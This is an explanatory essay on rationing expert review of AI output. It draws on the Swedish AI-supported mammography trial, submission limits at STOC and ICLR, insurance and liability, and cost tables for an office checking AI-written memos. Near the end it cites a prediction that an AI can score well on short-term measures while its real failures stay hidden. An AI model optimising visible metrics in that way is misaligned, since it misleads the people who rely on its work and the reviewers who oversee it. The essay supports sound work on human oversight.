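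Cancer was much more common in examinations with high scores. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 that scored 7 or less. The examinations that scored 10 were 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening didn't find and which were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

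| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. The researchers counted readings but didn't time them. The saving would be about 970 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

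The result for interval cancers is less impressive than it looks in the table. The data fit anything from 35% fewer in the AI group to 18% more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms for many years, or ever. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. In the full trial, radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. The trial is therefore strong evidence that radiologists could do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that women were better off.

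It also can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the readings differently. The AI changed the number of readers and also marked suspicious areas for them, and those marks may account for most of the extra cancers found. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a paper on another screening study called GEMINI, gives some idea of the effect of the division alone. It models rules under which the AI replaces the second reader for some examinations. One rule would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading found. A more cautious rule would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

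### What carries over to other work

Giving every item the same amount of expert attention can be very wasteful, and an office can use a good risk score to decide which items are worth a second look. This lesson from the trial carries over fairly directly, but other features of the trial are harder to reproduce.

The radiologists went from two readings to one, so one of them still read even the examinations that scored 7 or less. Reading those took about 100 hours of their time for each cancer found. The office's plan, by contrast, leaves 27 memos and nearly all the form extractions unread, and the trial doesn't show that this is safe.

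The AI also scored images it hadn't made, whereas an AI that scores its own memo can overlook the same faults it overlooked while writing. Researchers can also eventually find out whether a mammogram was scored correctly. The AI's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with cancers confirmed by biopsy. Missed cancers can later be found in medical records, but no registry records the faults in regulatory memos.

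The score was still much better at picking out cancers that radiologists could already find. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of the interval cancers did. An office that tests its risk score only on errors that reviewers caught will likewise overrate it.

The trial took place at one reading centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and results can differ a lot in other settings. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. AI support reduced the share of cancers that pairs of radiologists found from 81% to 75%, but it also cut false alarms. The researchers had tuned the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. England has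 started a much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Of the office's outputs, form extractions are the most like mammograms because they are short, uniform and numerous. The memos are more like open-ended medical reasoning, which Sánchez reviews separately from tasks such as reading images. The strongest evidence of benefit for those image tasks comes from screening mammography and colonoscopy.

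### Alternatives to more checking

Sometimes changing the work prevents more loss than reassigning reviewers. One way is to make actions easier to undo. Suppose the office sends a small test payment to every new account and waits for the supplier to confirm it, which cuts the average loss from a wrong payment change from $10,000 to $1,000. That saves $36,000 a week, as much as checking all 200 changes did. Checking payment changes now prevents only $1.20 of loss a minute, so the reviewers can spend all 120 hours on memos and prevent another $64,000. The total saved each week rises from $72,800 to $100,000, so the test payments are worthwhile if the delay and extra work cost less than $136 per change.

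Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI systems that handle customer requests. The AI may draft the explanation of a refund, but it can't issue the refund until the refund has passed a separate check. Most of the text then needs no reviewer, because it can't trigger a payment.

#### Limiting what enters the queue

An organisation can also take in less work to review. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the last two years. For its 2027 meeting, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the expected increase to AI, which now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field.

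The committee limited each author to five submissions, put authors' names on them and made them public. It also asked for a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The requirement is clever because someone who understands the proof can make the video with little effort, while someone who doesn't will find it very hard. Reviewers can use the video to judge the author, but they still have to find any error in the proof.

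Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as before. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules, and a limit of five affects only very prolific authors. Besides slowing growth, the committee wanted, among other aims, speakers who could answer questions about their own papers, which the number of submissions doesn't measure.

The machine-learning conference ICLR allows only one paper from a team in which nobody is qualified to review. Such teams add to the reviewing load without sharing it, and they wrote about 20% of the 2026 submissions. Even those of their papers that got a full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers whose authors included reviewers. The organisers admit that some of these teams' papers were excellent, and that the rule tempts qualified researchers to lend their names to work they didn't do. ICLR also limits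 each author to 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so this limit can't reduce the total much.

The office has an easier task than a conference because it commissions the memos it reviews. It could ask whoever requests a memo to explain in two sentences what decision depends on it. If ten of the 50 memos prove unnecessary, the office avoids up to $40,000 of expected losses without using any reviewer time.

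#### Insurance, liability and doing without AI

Insurance protects the office from a loss that would close it, but it doesn't improve the memos. An insurer that knew the error rate would charge at least $4,000 to cover an unchecked memo and $2,400 to cover a checked one. The office would still pay for its errors, but through more predictable premiums. The $1,600 difference would give it an obvious reason to spend $180 on the check.

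Liability matters most when the loss falls on someone else. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm that checks its AI carefully also produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free, so each firm checks too little. They favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails. They also expect AI companies to compete on how much of the risk they can cover, since the software will be cheap. Liability works only if someone can trace a loss to the AI's error, which will often be difficult when the loss appears years later.

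The office could also stop using AI for the task. Having a specialist write a memo by hand costs $360, and 5% of memos written this way are wrong.

| How the office gets a memo | Labour | Average loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unchecked | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| AI, with a three-hour check | $180 | $2,400 | $2,580 |
| Specialist, by hand | $360 | $1,000 | $1,360 |

Writing the 50 memos by hand is clearly the cheapest option if the office can hire the specialists, but it would take 300 hours a week. With only 120 hours for everything, checking is a slightly better use of time, because it prevents $8.89 of losses a minute and writing by hand prevents $8.33. A shortage of people can therefore justify using AI for work that the office would do better without it, but only while the shortage lasts. A memo worth less than $1,360 to the office isn't worth commissioning from anyone.

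### When errors are serious and reviewers miss most of them

Some people let AI do work like the memos and have their best experts focus on checking it, while others keep AI out until checking improves.

Catalini and colleagues predict that experts will concentrate where firms using AI have to pay for the AI's failures, such as in healthcare, finance and defence. Even there, they expect AI output to outgrow the supply of experts, and conclude that rationing and sampling are inevitable. They also expect the top experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure results, leaving everyone else with automation that comes with no guarantee.

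They are especially pessimistic about work with slow feedback, such as corporate strategy, because an AI can do well on short-term measures like quarterly figures while its real failures stay hidden.

Better tools can increase the amount of work an expert can check. In the Swedish trial, a good risk score and marks on the images let radiologists cover the same number of women with 44% fewer readings, and the measured results were at least as good. If other fields can do the same, a limited supply of experts needn't leave most AI work unchecked.

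The strength of this reply depends on how fast the work grows. A 44% saving lets the same experts cover about 1.8 times as much, but if AI output doubles every year, growth uses up that extra capacity in ten months. Screening avoids this problem because better reading doesn't increase the number of women to screen. A firm can avoid it too by limiting how much AI work it commissions, so rationing is inevitable only for firms that let their output exceed what their reviewers can check. The point about slow feedback is harder to answer, because radiologists can learn from outcomes within about two years, while a strategy consultant may never find out which advice was wrong.

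The case for concentrating experts is strongest when the AI will do the work whatever the reviewers decide. An hour spent reviewing the memos then prevents over $500 of losses, even though reviewers miss most of the errors. The case for keeping AI out comes from Green, who worries that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Even under the office's best plan, errors in the memos still cost $163,200 a week.

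The choice between AI and handwritten memos depends on how many errors reviewers catch, at least when the office can hire. On the office's figures, an AI memo plus a three-hour check becomes cheaper than a handwritten memo once reviewers catch more than about 70% of the errors. The office can test this by deleting exceptions from old memos and counting how many its reviewers notice are missing. If they notice 80%, it makes sense to use AI and have the experts check its memos. If they notice only 40%, the experts should write the memos themselves. Where errors take years to surface and nobody knows what a realistic one would look like, this test is impossible, and those who want to use AI have no evidence that their experts would catch its mistakes.

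The office can make different choices for different memos. Abbas and colleagues recommend that AI systems advising clinicians handle a narrow range of tasks, frequently refuse to answer, and refer questions to a clinician. Similarly, the AI could write the routine memos, which it gets wrong only 4% of the time in the earlier example, and leave the others to specialists. This would also keep some people practised enough to check the AI's work. The main argument against restricting the AI to routine memos is that some clients have no specialist to turn to. Their only alternative to AI memos that are wrong one time in five is no advice at all.
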